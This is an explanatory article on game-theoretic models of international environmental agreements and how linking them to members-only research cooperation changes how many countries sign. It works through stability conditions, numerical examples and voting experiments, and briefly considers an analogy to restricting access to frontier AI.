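# Linking environmental agreements to members-only research cooperation, and what the result implies for access to frontier AI

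## Why environmental agreements stay small and how a members-only benefit changes that

An international environmental agreement is a treaty in which governments promise to protect a shared resource, such as the climate, the ozone layer or an ocean fishery. There is no world government to make countries sign or comply, so a country signs only if signing serves its own interest. Since the early 1990s, economists have used game theory to work out how many countries will sign.

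A stable climate is a public good, meaning that no country can be excluded from its benefits. A country can therefore benefit from other countries' abatement (cuts in emissions) without signing an agreement or sharing the cost, which economists call free-riding. In the standard models, free-riding keeps ambitious agreements very small. Often only three countries sign, however many could join.

In the 1990s the Italian economists Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco studied a remedy, tying the treaty to a second agreement whose benefits can be limited to members. Their example was a research club, a group of countries that share research results with one another. Such a benefit is called a club good, and requiring countries to join both agreements or neither is called issue linkage. In the models, linkage can enlarge the group that signs, sometimes to include every country.

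International agreements on AI have a similar problem, because a safety rule burdens the country that adopts it while other countries share in the lower risk. The countries that control the most capable AI models might be able to reserve access for signatories, which could give other countries a reason to join, as shared research does in the environmental models.

### The two-stage game

Carraro's *Beyond Kyoto* (1998) set out the basic game for an OECD workshop held the year after the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty in which a group of mostly rich countries agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. At the time, it was unclear whether the remaining countries would ever join them.

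In the first stage of the game, all countries decide simultaneously whether to sign. The signatories form a coalition of size c. In the second stage, countries set their abatement. Members choose theirs jointly to maximize their total payoff, while each outsider maximizes its own. When deciding whether to sign, countries know how much abatement a coalition of any given size will carry out.

Carraro added several assumptions to keep the game tractable. The countries are identical, and members split their joint payoff equally. Only one agreement is on offer, so countries that stay out cannot form a rival group. Membership is open, so members cannot refuse a country that wants to join. A country considering leaving expects the others to remain signatories but to adjust how much they abate.

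Three conditions determine which coalitions can form. Let P(c) be a member's payoff and Q(c) an outsider's payoff when c countries have signed, and let P(0) be any country's payoff when there is no agreement.

- **Profitability:** P(c) ≥ P(0). Each member does at least as well as it would if no agreement existed.
- **Internal stability:** P(c) ≥ Q(c−1). No member gains by leaving, given that its departure shrinks the coalition to c−1.
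- **External stability:** Q(c) > P(c+1). No outsider gains by joining, given that its arrival enlarges the coalition to c+1.

A coalition that meets the second and third conditions is stable. Profitability is a much weaker requirement. An agreement can make every member better off than it would be with no agreement and still collapse, because each member would do even better by leaving while the others stay.

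The two stability conditions come from the theory of cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) studies an industry in which some firms form a cartel and hold back output to raise the price, while the rest sell as much as they like at that price. The firms outside earn more than the firms inside, but a member may still lose by quitting, because its exit lowers the price and it has to sell at the lower price too.

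D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that some stable cartel always exists when there is a finite number of identical firms. The proof starts with a cartel of one firm, which has nothing to gain by dissolving itself. If no outsider wants to join, that cartel is stable. If an outsider does want to join, a cartel of two must be internally stable, meaning neither member wants to leave, because the second firm gained by joining. The same reasoning applies to a third firm, and so on until no outsider wants to join or every firm is inside. In their worked example, with linear demand and quadratic costs, the stable cartel has exactly three firms in any industry of four or more. If the firms are so small that none can move the price by leaving, no cartel is stable.

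Environmental treaties have the same structure, with abatement in place of the high price. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, applied the conditions to countries that share a pollution problem. They found that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, was more pessimistic, concluding that when many countries share the resource, a self-enforcing agreement can do little to improve on no cooperation.

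### Six countries, three signatures

Carraro illustrated the result with six countries. Each country's payoff is the total abatement of all six minus half the square of its own. A unit of abatement is therefore worth 1 to every country, wherever it takes place, and each further unit costs the country that makes it more than the last.

A country acting alone abates until one more unit would cost it more than the 1 it gets back, which happens at an abatement of 1. A member of a coalition of size c counts the benefit to all c members and so abates c. Total abatement is therefore c² from the members plus 6−c from the outsiders. With no agreement every country has a payoff of 6 − ½, or 5.5. Relative to that baseline, some algebra gives

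- each member (c−1)²/2,
- each outsider c(c−1).

A member that leaves a coalition of size c becomes an outsider to a coalition of size c−1. Its gain from leaving is (c−1)(c−2) − (c−1)²/2, which simplifies to (c−1)(c−3)/2.

| Coalition size | Each member's payoff | Each outsider's payoff | A member's gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 12 | 1.5 |
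| 5 | 8 | 20 | 4 |
| 6 | 12.5 | no outsiders | 7.5 |

Every coalition in the table is profitable, and members do better as it grows. In the full coalition of six, each country gets 12.5, but a country that leaves gets 20 because the other five keep abating heavily. Members also gain by leaving a coalition of five or four. In a coalition of three, a member gets 2 whether it stays or leaves, and a fourth country would not join because its payoff would fall from 6 to 4.5, so three countries sign.

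A country that leaves a coalition saves on abatement costs but loses some of the benefit of other countries' abatement. When a country leaves a coalition of four, it cuts its own abatement from 4 to 1 and saves 7.5 in costs. The three remaining members each abate 3 instead of 4, because they no longer count the benefit to the leaver. Total abatement falls by 6, so every country, including the leaver, loses 6 in benefits. The leaver's net gain is 1.5. In a coalition of c members, the leaver saves (c²−1)/2 and loses 2(c−1). The saving grows faster than the loss as c increases, and exceeds it when the coalition has more than three members.

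When a member leaves, the remaining members abate less because that is now their best choice. This makes the punishment for leaving credible, but it is too mild to hold a large group together.

The number three depends on Carraro's assumption that a country indifferent between signing and staying out will sign. Without that assumption, a coalition of two is also stable, as Harstad (2024) noted in a survey of this literature in *On International Cooperation*. Having no signatories is also an equilibrium, because one country signing alone would change nothing.

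When three of the six countries sign, total abatement rises from 6 to 12, compared with 36 in the full coalition, and the six countries together gain 24 of the 75 units that full cooperation would add. This share drops quickly as the number of countries grows. In *The economics of international agreements*, a 1995 report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Barrett worked out the same kind of payoff for ten countries. Three again sign, and global net benefits rise from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise them to 200,000, so the agreement achieves 12% of the possible gain. With a hundred countries, the formulas above give about 0.1%.

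Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, described the model of free-riding as a game of chicken. A player's best move in chicken depends on how many others have given way, whereas in a prisoners' dilemma refusing to cooperate is always best. In the model, a country wants to sign if hardly anyone has, and wants to stay out once enough others are in. The outcome is therefore a mixture of signatories and free-riders, even among identical countries. Since the free-riders do better (6 against 2), each government would prefer that others sign. The model does not explain how three of them end up as signatories, a weakness that Barrett admitted in the FAO report.

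Harstad showed that, within this family of payoffs, the number of countries that sign does not depend on the size of the benefit from abatement or the steepness of its cost, because both affect the rewards for staying and leaving in the same proportion. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, proved a more general result. If benefits are linear and the cost of an extra unit of abatement rises at a steady or increasing rate, no more than three countries sign. If that cost rises quickly at first and then levels off over some range, which can happen when a country has several technologies to choose from, the stable coalition can be of any size.

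Other assumptions can make the stable coalition smaller or larger. Outsiders may emit more whenever members emit less, which economists call carbon leakage. In Carraro's second example, leakage is so strong that a coalition benefits its members only if there are at least five, and no coalition is stable. Larger coalitions can hold if a government expects its own exit to set off others. Harstad reported that under this assumption, in a game where countries can leave but not return, coalitions of 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20 are all stable. The six-country table shows why five is stable. If one country left, another would follow, and the first would go from 8 as a member to 6 as an outsider to a coalition of three.

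Real treaties often have far more than three members. By Harstad's count, 37 countries took on binding cuts under the Kyoto Protocol, and 195 signed the Paris Agreement of 2015. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the model's, because signatories in the model cut emissions by as much as is best for the group as a whole, while governments under the Paris Agreement choose their own pledges, which are not legally binding. The model's prediction of a small membership applies to agreements that require deep cuts, whereas a treaty that requires little can attract nearly every country.

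### Adding a research club

Carraro discussed three ways of getting more countries to sign. Members could pay outsiders to join, but among identical countries this works only if the original members commit themselves to staying, which they cannot do in the game. They could threaten outsiders with trade sanctions, but outsiders may not believe the threat because sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. Or they could link the treaty to a club good, so that a country that free-rides on abatement loses a benefit available only to members.

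The following extension of the six-country example illustrates the mechanism but is not a published result. Suppose the signatories also run a research club, and each contributes research worth g to any other country that can use it. A member of a coalition of size c then receives g(c−1) on top of its payoff from abatement. Let λ be the outsider spillover, the share of the club's benefit that non-members still receive, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). An outsider to a club of k members receives λgk.

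Now take a member that is thinking of leaving. On abatement it gains (c−1)(c−3)/2, as before. On research it gives up g(c−1), but it still picks up λg(c−1) from the c−1 countries that remain. The difference, (1−λ)g(c−1), is the exclusive premium: what a country loses in club benefits by being outside. The member stays if the premium is at least as large as the gain on abatement:

(1−λ)g(c−1) ≥ (c−1)(c−3)/2

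Dividing both sides by c−1 and rearranging gives

c ≤ 3 + 2(1−λ)g.

An outsider joins if the enlarged coalition would still satisfy the inequality. The stable size is therefore the largest whole number not above 3 + 2(1−λ)g, capped at six because there are only six countries. Without a club, g is zero and the stable size is the original three.

The table below shows a member's net gain from leaving when g = 1.5, counting both abatement and research. A member stays when this gain is zero or negative.

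| Outsider spillover λ | Leaving 3 | Leaving 4 | Leaving 5 | Leaving 6 | Stable size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 1/3 | −2 | −1.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2/3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 3 |

With no spillover all six countries sign. A country that left would gain 7.5 on abatement and lose the research of five partners, worth 1.5 each, which is also 7.5. Let a third of the research reach outsiders and the sixth country drops out. When everything reaches outsiders, the club has become a second public good, and the coalition is back at three. (The value 1.5 puts each stable size exactly on a tie. With g = 1.6 the sizes are the same and the ties disappear, except in the last row, where g plays no part.)

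Under the formula, holding six countries together requires an exclusive premium of 7.5 per country, or 60% of the 12.5 that each gets from full cooperation on abatement. For n countries the fraction is (n−3)/(n−1), which is 78% for ten countries and 98% for a hundred. A small premium can raise the number of signatories from three to four, but a full coalition of many countries needs a club worth nearly as much to each member as the whole gain on abatement. Spillovers increase the required benefit further, because only the part of the research that outsiders cannot get gives countries a reason to join. If half of the research reaches outsiders, g has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

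Several simplifications make the illustration more favorable to linkage than the published models are. It assumes that sharing research involves no expense and that every new member makes the club more valuable to existing members. In Carraro and Siniscalco's original model, the countries' firms compete with one another, so a member's advantage from shared research shrinks as more countries acquire it. The illustration also assumes that members would exclude a non-signatory. Each member would then lose that country's research, worth g, so they might prefer to let it into the club even if it hadn't signed the treaty. Exclusion is credible only if the members would still want to carry it out after the country had refused to sign.

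The spillover depends partly on policy. Carraro and Marchiori (2003), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, noted that how well members can keep research to themselves depends on whether they can patent it, how long the patent lasts and how much it covers.

### The older use of linkage

Negotiators linked issues to even out unequal gains long before anyone used linkage against free-riding. Suppose one treaty would give country A a gain of 5 and country B a loss of 2, while a second would give A a loss of 2 and B a gain of 5. Neither treaty would get both signatures by itself, but as a package they leave each country 3 better off. Each country's gain on one treaty compensates for its loss on the other, as a side payment would, without any money changing hands.

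Carraro and Marchiori traced the general idea of linkage to Tollison and Willett (1979) and Sebenius (1983), who proposed it for subjects such as security and international finance and warned that it makes negotiations harder. They credited Folmer and co-authors (1993) and Cesar and de Zeeuw (1996) with introducing it to the economics of environmental treaties as a way to address differences between countries. That credit is open to dispute. *How regime theory and the economic theory of international environmental cooperation can learn from each other* cites a similar attribution by Carraro as evidence that economists overlook what political scientists have written about the same treaties.

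The older use addresses the profitability condition by making an agreement worthwhile for a country that would otherwise lose from it. It does not in itself make the agreement stable. If both treaties in the package produce public goods, a country that gains from the package can still gain more by leaving and enjoying what the others provide. The older use would not help in Carraro's six-country example, because the countries are identical and all of them profit from a coalition of any size. The larger coalitions break up because of free-riding, and linkage can prevent that only if the second issue offers something members can withhold from non-members.

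Economists have also proposed linking environmental agreements to benefits other than research. Carraro and Marchiori's survey of earlier work includes proposals by Barrett to link environmental protection to trade liberalisation, and by Mohr and Thomas to link climate negotiations to swaps of international debt. As in the formula, whether each link would work depends on how much of the benefit a country loses by staying outside. Most of these studies take the link as given, but governments would have to decide separately whether to tie the two negotiations together, and doing so has its own drawbacks.

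## The first model: Carraro and Siniscalco on sharing research among signatories

Carraro and Siniscalco introduced the idea of linking environmental agreements to research cooperation in *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (1995), a discussion paper that they also published as a chapter of *International Environmental Negotiations* in 1997. They tied an environmental agreement that is profitable but unstable to a research agreement that is both profitable and stable.

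The illustration in the previous section assumed that every research partner adds the same fixed amount to a member's payoff. Carraro and Siniscalco instead derived the benefit from competition between firms. This makes the club attractive to outsiders, but also means members may not want everyone to join.

### How the model works

El-Sayed and Rubio (2013), in *Sharing R&D Investments in Cleaner Technologies to Mitigate Climate Change*, describe the order of moves:

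1. Each government decides whether to sign.
2. The signatories jointly set an emission target for their firms and require them to share research. Each outsider sets its own policy alone.
3. All firms decide at the same time, each for itself, how much research to do and how much to produce.

Each country has one firm, and all the firms sell in a single world market where each is large enough to affect the price. Research lowers both a firm's production costs and its emissions, so the technology a member's firm gets from its partners makes the target easier to meet and the product cheaper to make. The cost of research rises with the square of the amount, so each additional unit costs more than the one before.

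In the model, firms in member countries share research at a fixed rate, s, between 0 and 1. A member's firm can use all of its own research plus a share s of the research done by the other members' firms. Suppose five countries sign, each firm does 10 units of research, and s is one half. Each member's firm can then use 10 + ½ × 40 = 30 units, while an outsider's firm that also does 10 units can use only those 10. Carraro and Siniscalco set the outsider spillover, λ, to zero. This is the most favorable assumption for linkage, and later models drop it.

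A country that leaves the linked agreement loses sales because its firm must compete against firms that still share research. If it would lose enough profit by leaving, the country stays.

According to El-Sayed and Rubio, Carraro and Siniscalco used a numerical example to show that linkage can stabilize an agreement that would otherwise collapse. The example doesn't show how often this happens, or for which combinations of research costs, market demand and environmental damage. In 1998, Carraro wrote only that linkage may bring in all countries if they are identical, depending on how the benefits of the club compare with those of the treaty.

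Linking the agreements may not make countries better off. If the research agreement is stable on its own, governments could have it without an environmental treaty, and linking the two puts it at risk. Heumesser (2008), in *Designing Research Coalition in Promoting GEOSS*, a survey of research coalitions, restates a condition that Carraro and Siniscalco gave in 1995. Suppose every country would join the research agreement alone and would also join the linked one. The link is then an improvement if each country gets at least as much from the linked agreement as a country that had signed both agreements separately.

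The earlier six-country example, with research worth 1.5 per partner and no spillover to outsiders, easily meets this condition. With separate agreements, three countries sign the treaty and gain 2 each, and all six share research worth 7.5 each. A country in both agreements gets 9.5, while one that shares research but free-rides on the treaty gets 13.5 and is therefore harder to satisfy. Under the linked agreement, all six sign and each gets 20.

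### Why members may want to close the door

In the basic game, every new signatory makes the members better off, so they have no reason to turn anyone away. Research sharing is different because it both lowers the costs of a member's firm and gives that firm a cost advantage over competitors outside the club, which increases its market share. As more countries join, the firm has this advantage over fewer competitors, and once every country has joined, it has none. Carraro and Siniscalco added in their 1997 review that research cooperation has diminishing returns. A member's payoff can therefore rise with the first few signatories and then fall.

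The best size for the members may then be smaller than the stable size. If the members can refuse entry, they stop at that smaller size. In that case, Carraro and Siniscalco's review divides the countries into three groups: members, countries that want to join but cannot, and free-riders that would not join even if invited.

The six-country example can produce all three. Suppose each member of a coalition of size c gets a club benefit of k(c−1)(6−c) on top of its payoff from abatement, where k measures how valuable the club is. The factor (c−1) counts the partners that share research with the member, and (6−c) counts the competitors that lack it. As before, this is an illustration, not a published result. With k = 2, the payoffs are as follows.

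| Coalition size | Club benefit | Member's total payoff | Outsider's payoff | Member's gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8.5 | 2 | −8.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 14 | 6 | −12 |
| 4 | 12 | 16.5 | 12 | −10.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 16 | 20 | −4 |
| 6 | 0 | 12.5 | no outsiders | 7.5 |

Under open membership, five countries sign. None of the five wants to leave, and the sixth prefers its payoff of 20 outside to the 12.5 it would get inside. But each member gets 16.5 in a coalition of four and only 16 in a coalition of five, so four members would refuse a fifth if they could. Either of the two countries left out would want to join, since joining would raise its payoff from 12 to 16.

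The four members each gain only 0.5 by keeping a fifth country out, while the other countries lose much more. The excluded country gets 12 instead of 16, and the free-rider gets 12 instead of 20. Total abatement is 18 units instead of 26.

This conflict arises only when the club is valuable enough. A member stays in a coalition of c countries if k(6−c) is at least (c−3)/2, so the stable size is four when k is at least ¼ but below 1, and five when k is 1 or more. Members prefer four to five only when k is above 1.75. Between 1 and 1.75, the club can hold five countries and its members don't want to reduce it to four. This fits Carraro's remark that the incentive to exclude appears when research makes up a large enough part of the combined benefit.

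A coalition of all six countries is unstable in this example for every value of k, because the club benefit is zero once everyone has joined. This result should not be taken too seriously, because the formula omits the lower production costs that members would still enjoy in a full coalition and any losses that outsiders suffer from the club's advantage. In the table, the sixth country free-rides on the abatement of the other five and loses nothing in the market, even though its firm faces five competitors with better technology. If its firm lost at least 7.5 in profits, the country would sign.

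Carraro concluded from the hump that linkage may reduce the number of signatories if members can shut others out. For example, if the club's benefit was large and peaked at two members, the linked treaty could have two signatories instead of the three it would have had alone. When countries differ, they may also disagree about whom to exclude. One country may want two particular partners, who would both prefer someone else. Then there may be no agreement that holds, even though at least one coalition would have been stable had it formed.

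### What the theory of research joint ventures adds

Economists had already studied research sharing among competing firms, mainly because antitrust authorities had to decide whether to allow it. Much of this work builds on a 1988 article by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, two of the economists who formulated the cartel conditions in the previous section. In their model, two firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Some of each firm's research leaks to the other.

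*Strategic R&D Cooperatives* (Hinloopen, 1998) summarizes the main finding that firms that set their research budgets jointly do more research than competing firms if a lot of it leaks, and less if little does. A firm that decides alone ignores the effect of its research on the other firm's profits. When most of the research leaks, that effect is largely a benefit, so firms deciding together do more research. When little leaks, research mostly takes away the other firm's customers, so they do less.

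Hinloopen also separated two arrangements that earlier papers had not distinguished. In a research cartel, firms coordinate how much research each will do but don't exchange results. In a research joint venture, they share results but each sets its own budget. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin analyzed research cartels. Carraro and Siniscalco's club is closer to a joint venture, since the governments require sharing and the firms choose their own research.

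A firm has less reason to pay for research that its competitors will receive. Heumesser reproduces a formula by Poyago-Theotoky (1995) for an industry of n firms that each choose their research separately. According to the formula, each firm does only 1/n as much research when all results are shared as when none are. Since each firm can use the research of all n, its production costs are the same as they would be without sharing. The firms save on research but make no more technical progress than they would have without sharing.

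Partial sharing can reduce unit costs more than either no sharing or full sharing. With the values Poyago-Theotoky used for ten firms, the formula gives a reduction of about 0.8 with no sharing, 2.5 when firms share half of their research, and 0.8 again when they share everything. The formula is for an industry without outsiders, so it doesn't apply exactly to a club that some countries have not joined. But it suggests that signatories who want better technology should not simply maximize the sharing rate.

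### Open and exclusive membership

Yi (1998), in *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains*, studied how different membership rules affect a club of competing firms. Each firm starts with one unit of a productive asset, such as technical knowledge, and members can use one another's, so a larger club has lower production costs. The model has no environmental treaty and no free-riding, so it isolates the market side of Carraro and Siniscalco's argument.

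Yi worked through a simple example that goes back to Bloch (1995). Each unit of the asset lowers the unit cost of production by 1, and the price falls by 1 for each unit sold. The table applies Yi's profit formula to six firms with only one club, in a market where the highest price anyone would pay is 20 above the unit cost of a firm without the asset.

| Firms in the club | Each member's profit | Each outsider's profit |
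|---|---|---|
| none | no members | 9.0 |
| 2 | 13.8 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 18.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 17.2 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 13.8 | no outsiders |

As before, members' profits rise and then fall as the club grows, with a peak at four members. But outsiders' profits fall as the club grows, which the earlier formula left out. Once five firms have joined, the sixth has almost no business left. It would earn 13.8 by joining, so under open membership it joins. Yi proved that, for a wide range of cost and demand conditions, the only equilibrium when nobody can be refused is a club of the whole industry.

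The five members would prefer to keep the sixth firm out. Its asset lowers each member's unit cost by 1, but joining gives it access to five new assets and lowers its own unit cost by 5. It becomes a serious competitor, and each existing member loses 3.4 in profit. An entry fee can't compensate the members here, because the newcomer gains only 13.8 while they lose 16.8 in total. Yi showed more generally that side payments may fail for this reason. A club of the whole industry produces the most and charges the lowest price, so it may not maximize the industry's total profit.

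Adding these profits to the abatement payoffs extends the six-country example, which is still only an illustration. If a unit of profit counts as much as a unit of abatement benefit, each country gets 26.3 in the full coalition and would get 20 by leaving. All six sign, and no smaller coalition would give its members more. If profits count double, the full coalition is still stable under open membership, but each member gets only 40.1 in it, compared with 42.3 in a coalition of five. Five members that could exclude the sixth country would therefore do so. A club that takes business from outsiders can thus include every country, provided that its members cannot refuse applicants or do not want to.

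Whether members want to admit another country depends partly on whose interests their governments represent. Yi found that consumers always do best when the whole industry shares its assets, because output is then highest and the price lowest. In the example, the sixth firm's entry costs each member's firm 3.4, but if consumers are spread evenly over the six countries, those in each country gain 5.1 from the lower price. A government that gave its consumers the same weight as its firm would welcome the sixth country. The hump appears when governments care mainly about their own producers.

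Whether members admit everyone also depends on how their assets combine. In one of Yi's examples, each additional asset lowers costs by so much more than the last that members admit everyone even when they are free to refuse. In another, each additional asset lowers costs by less than the last, and an industry of 8 to 36 firms splits into three clubs.

Such splits show that countries shut out of one club may start another, which Carraro and Siniscalco's basic framework rules out by allowing only one agreement. In Yi's version of exclusive membership, a club forms only if all its prospective members agree, and the remaining firms can then form their own clubs. In the linear example, the main club includes about three quarters of the firms. With six firms, it has five members, rather than the four one would expect from the table. If four firms excluded the other two, those two would form their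 own club, and the profit of each of the four would fall from 18.4 to 16.0. If the four admit a fifth firm, the sixth has nobody to join, and each member earns 17.2.

Greenlee's *Endogenous Formation of Competitive Research Sharing Joint Ventures* (2005) examines firms that share research without maximizing joint profits, as they do in Carraro and Siniscalco's model. When ventures could limit their membership, at most three ventures formed over much of the range of spillovers he considered.

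Open membership has the opposite effect if outsiders benefit from the research too. *Endogenous formation of research coalitions with spillovers* (Yi and Shin, 2000) analyzes coalitions that set their research budgets jointly when a large part of the results reaches everyone. A large coalition does more research per member than a small one because its members take more of the benefit to others into account. Each member would therefore like to move to a smaller coalition and leave the cost to the large one. Open membership allows this, so the large coalition shrinks. If membership is exclusive, the smaller coalition can refuse newcomers, so larger coalitions survive and more research gets done. Even so, Heumesser reports that in Yi and Shin's simulations with five or more firms, the firms never all joined a single coalition under either rule.

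## Would countries choose to link the two agreements?

The models so far start with the link already in place, but governments would have to choose it, knowing that they could also negotiate the two agreements separately. Carraro and Marchiori added an earlier stage to the game, in which countries vote on whether to link the agreements before anyone signs. If they vote to link, each country signs both agreements or neither; otherwise, it can also sign just one. Governments then set their policies as in the basic game.

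Many countries may be happy to share research but unwilling to cut emissions deeply. Linking the two agreements brings some of them into the environmental treaty but keeps the rest out of the research club. Countries deciding whether to link therefore have to weigh the gain from a larger environmental coalition against the loss from a smaller research club.

### How the countries vote

As in the basic game, countries are identical, membership is open, and those that stay out of an agreement cannot form a rival one. Three further assumptions largely determine the result:

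- Payoffs are additive. A member of the linked agreement gets what a coalition of that size would yield on abatement, plus what a club of that size would yield on research.
- The vote must be unanimous. Carraro and Marchiori treat the link as a kind of constitutional rule, which countries settle before the real bargaining starts and which needs everyone's consent.
- A country votes for the link only if the worst payoff it could get with the link is higher than the best payoff it could get without it.

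The last assumption makes countries very cautious. When they vote, they don't know whether they will end up as signatories or free-riders.

The best payoff without a link depends on how many countries would share research anyway, which depends on the outsider spillover λ, the share of members' benefit that outsiders receive. Suppose research is worth 9 to each country when all six share it, but 12 to each member of a club of five, because those members have an advantage over one competitor. A country that left the full club would receive 12λ, so it stays as long as λ is at most ¾. Above that threshold, some countries prefer to stay out and benefit from the research that leaks, so the club ends up smaller. Carraro and Marchiori define the same threshold in terms of excludability, which is 1−λ.

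### A larger coalition and a smaller club

Carraro and Marchiori proved that the linked coalition is never larger than the research club would be on its own. Suppose the link has attracted more countries than would have signed the environmental treaty alone. At that size, each member would gain on abatement by leaving. Since it stays, leaving must cost it at least as much in research. Belonging to a research club of that size is therefore worthwhile even without the treaty, so a separate club would have at least as many members. (This last step assumes that once a research club is too large to hold its members, it remains so at every larger size.)

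When research leaks little, every country would join the research agreement on its own. The best position without a link is then to share research with everyone while free-riding on the treaty. With a link, signatories usually do worse than free-riders, so the worst position is to be a signatory. Let c be the size of the linked coalition, a the size of the treaty's coalition without a link, and R(c) the research benefit to each member of a club of c. As before, P and Q are the abatement payoffs of members and outsiders. Countries adopt the link if

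P(c) − Q(a) > R(n) − R(c).

The left side is what a former free-rider gains on abatement by joining the larger coalition, and the right side is what it loses because fewer countries share research.

In the six-country example, the treaty alone has three signatories, and each free-rider gets a payoff of 6. The table covers the case where no research reaches outsiders and each partner's research is worth g.

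| Research value g | Linked coalition | Worst payoff with the link | Best payoff without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 + 1.5 = 6 | 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 | refused |
| 1 | 5 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 6 + 5 = 11 | adopted |
| 1.5 | 6 | 12.5 + 7.5 = 20 | 6 + 7.5 = 13.5 | adopted |

When g is 1, a former free-rider gains 8 − 6 = 2 on abatement and loses 5 − 4 = 1 on research, so the link passes. When g is 0.5, it loses 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 on abatement. That loss alone makes the link fail, even though the link would have added a fourth signatory and raised total abatement from 12 to 18.

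A country that free-rides on three others' abatement already does well, so it would do better as a signatory only if the coalition had at least five members. Carraro and Marchiori stress that countries will not choose the link unless P(c) exceeds Q(a), however little research they would lose.

A link is harder to pass when there are more countries, because it then excludes more potential research partners. With twenty countries and g = 3.6, a link would raise the number of treaty signatories from three to ten, and total abatement from 26 to 110. The vote would still fail, because a former free-rider would gain 34.5 on abatement but lose 36 on research when the ten countries outside the treaty stopped sharing theirs. By the same formulas, a link among twenty countries passes only if at least eleven of them would sign.

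The comparison changes if signatories of the linked agreement do better than outsiders, which can happen when club benefits are hump-shaped. In the previous section's hump-shaped example, this happens once k exceeds 3. Outsiders are then the worst off under the link, so countries adopt it if an outsider gains more from the larger coalition's abatement than it loses by being outside the research club.

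### When research leaks

Above the spillover threshold, some countries would stay out of the research agreement even if it were separate. Carraro and Marchiori assume that these countries do better than the members, since they receive much of the research without joining. Without a link, a country therefore does best by free-riding on both agreements. The adoption condition then uses the payoff of a free-rider on the research club instead of R(n), the payoff of a member of the full club.

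As before, leaks also shrink the linked coalition. The six-country example isolates this effect because sharing is free and every country would join a separate research club at any spillover below 1. If g is 3 and λ is 0.6, the linked coalition has five members, the same as when g is 1 and nothing leaks. But the research loss from having one fewer partner is now 3, while the gain on abatement is still 2, so the countries refuse the link. The size of the coalition depends on the part of the research that outsiders cannot get, but the vote depends on the value of all the research. Valuable but leaky research is therefore a poor candidate for linking, even where it would hold a large coalition together.

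Refusing the link can also be the right decision for the countries as a group. If g is 6 and λ is 0.9, the link adds one signatory to the treaty and removes two countries from the research club. Those two still receive most of the research but no longer contribute any. The total payoff of the six countries falls from 204 to about 157. *Issue linkage*, a later theoretical paper by Currarini and Marchiori (2022), reaches a similar conclusion. When the two issues are independent, any welfare gain from linking them depends on the second issue being almost perfectly excludable.

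### How much depends on the voting rule

A link that passes the cautious, unanimous vote makes every country better off, whichever role it ends up in. But because each country looks only at its worst case, countries also reject some links that would help them on average. When g is 0.5 and nothing leaks, for example, the link fails even though it would raise the total payoff from 39 to 48. A country that thought itself equally likely to end up in any of the six positions would expect 8 with the link and 6.5 without it, and would vote yes.

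According to Carraro and Marchiori, the conditions are less restrictive under majority voting. That cannot be true if identical countries all vote by the cautious rule without knowing their future roles, because they would all vote the same way. Majority voting matters when countries can foresee their roles. In the example with g = 0.5, suppose the three original signatories know they would sign again, and one of the free-riders knows it would become the fourth signatory.

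| Role without the link → with the link | Countries | Payoff without | Payoff with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatory → signatory | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Free-rider → signatory | 1 | 8.5 | 6 |
| Free-rider → free-rider | 2 | 8.5 | 12 |

Five countries would vote for the link, and the one that would lose from it would vote against. The link would pass under majority rule, but that country could veto it if unanimity were required. Real governments probably have some idea of which role they would play, so the voting rule could decide whether the agreements are linked.

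Negotiating two issues together also takes more time and effort. Carraro and Marchiori leave out these transaction costs, but note that they would add to the right side of the adoption condition. When g is 1, the gain on abatement exceeds the research loss by only 1, so an extra negotiating cost of 1 per country is enough to remove the incentive to link.

### Voting on a link in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested different voting rules on students in Germany, with trade as the linked issue instead of research. The students played in groups of five. In each round, a player could keep 5 tokens or contribute to a public good, and each contribution gave everyone in the group 2 tokens. Without a link, everyone also received the full gains from trade, worth 4 tokens per round in some groups and 12 in others. With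 a link, contributors and non-contributors lost the gains from trading with each other.

The linked game had two equilibria, one in which everyone contributes and one in which nobody does. Contributing was worthwhile only if enough others also contributed. A group could therefore adopt the link, fail to coordinate, and lose gains from trade it would otherwise have had.

Under one rule, a single vote was enough to impose the link, and no player then had to contribute. Under another, the link needed three votes out of five when the trade gains were large and four when they were small. If it passed, those who had voted for it had to contribute for the next five rounds. Each group voted four times, and twenty groups played under each combination of rule and trade gains.

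| Trade gains | Votes needed | Groups linked after first vote | Groups linked after last vote | Linked groups' average payoff after last vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 100% | 75% | 12.4 |
| Small | 4, with commitment | 40% | 75% | 14 |
| Large | 1 | 80% | 80% | 21.7 |
| Large | 3, with commitment | 50% | 95% | 21.6 |

Full cooperation would have paid 14 tokens with small trade gains and 22 with large ones. When one vote was enough to adopt the link, groups adopted it sooner but often failed to make it work (about half the time when trade gains were small), and those that failed rarely recovered. With a higher threshold and commitment, groups were slower to adopt the link, but nearly all that adopted it cooperated fully. Overall, this rule did better than the one-vote rule when trade gains were small and about as well when they were large.

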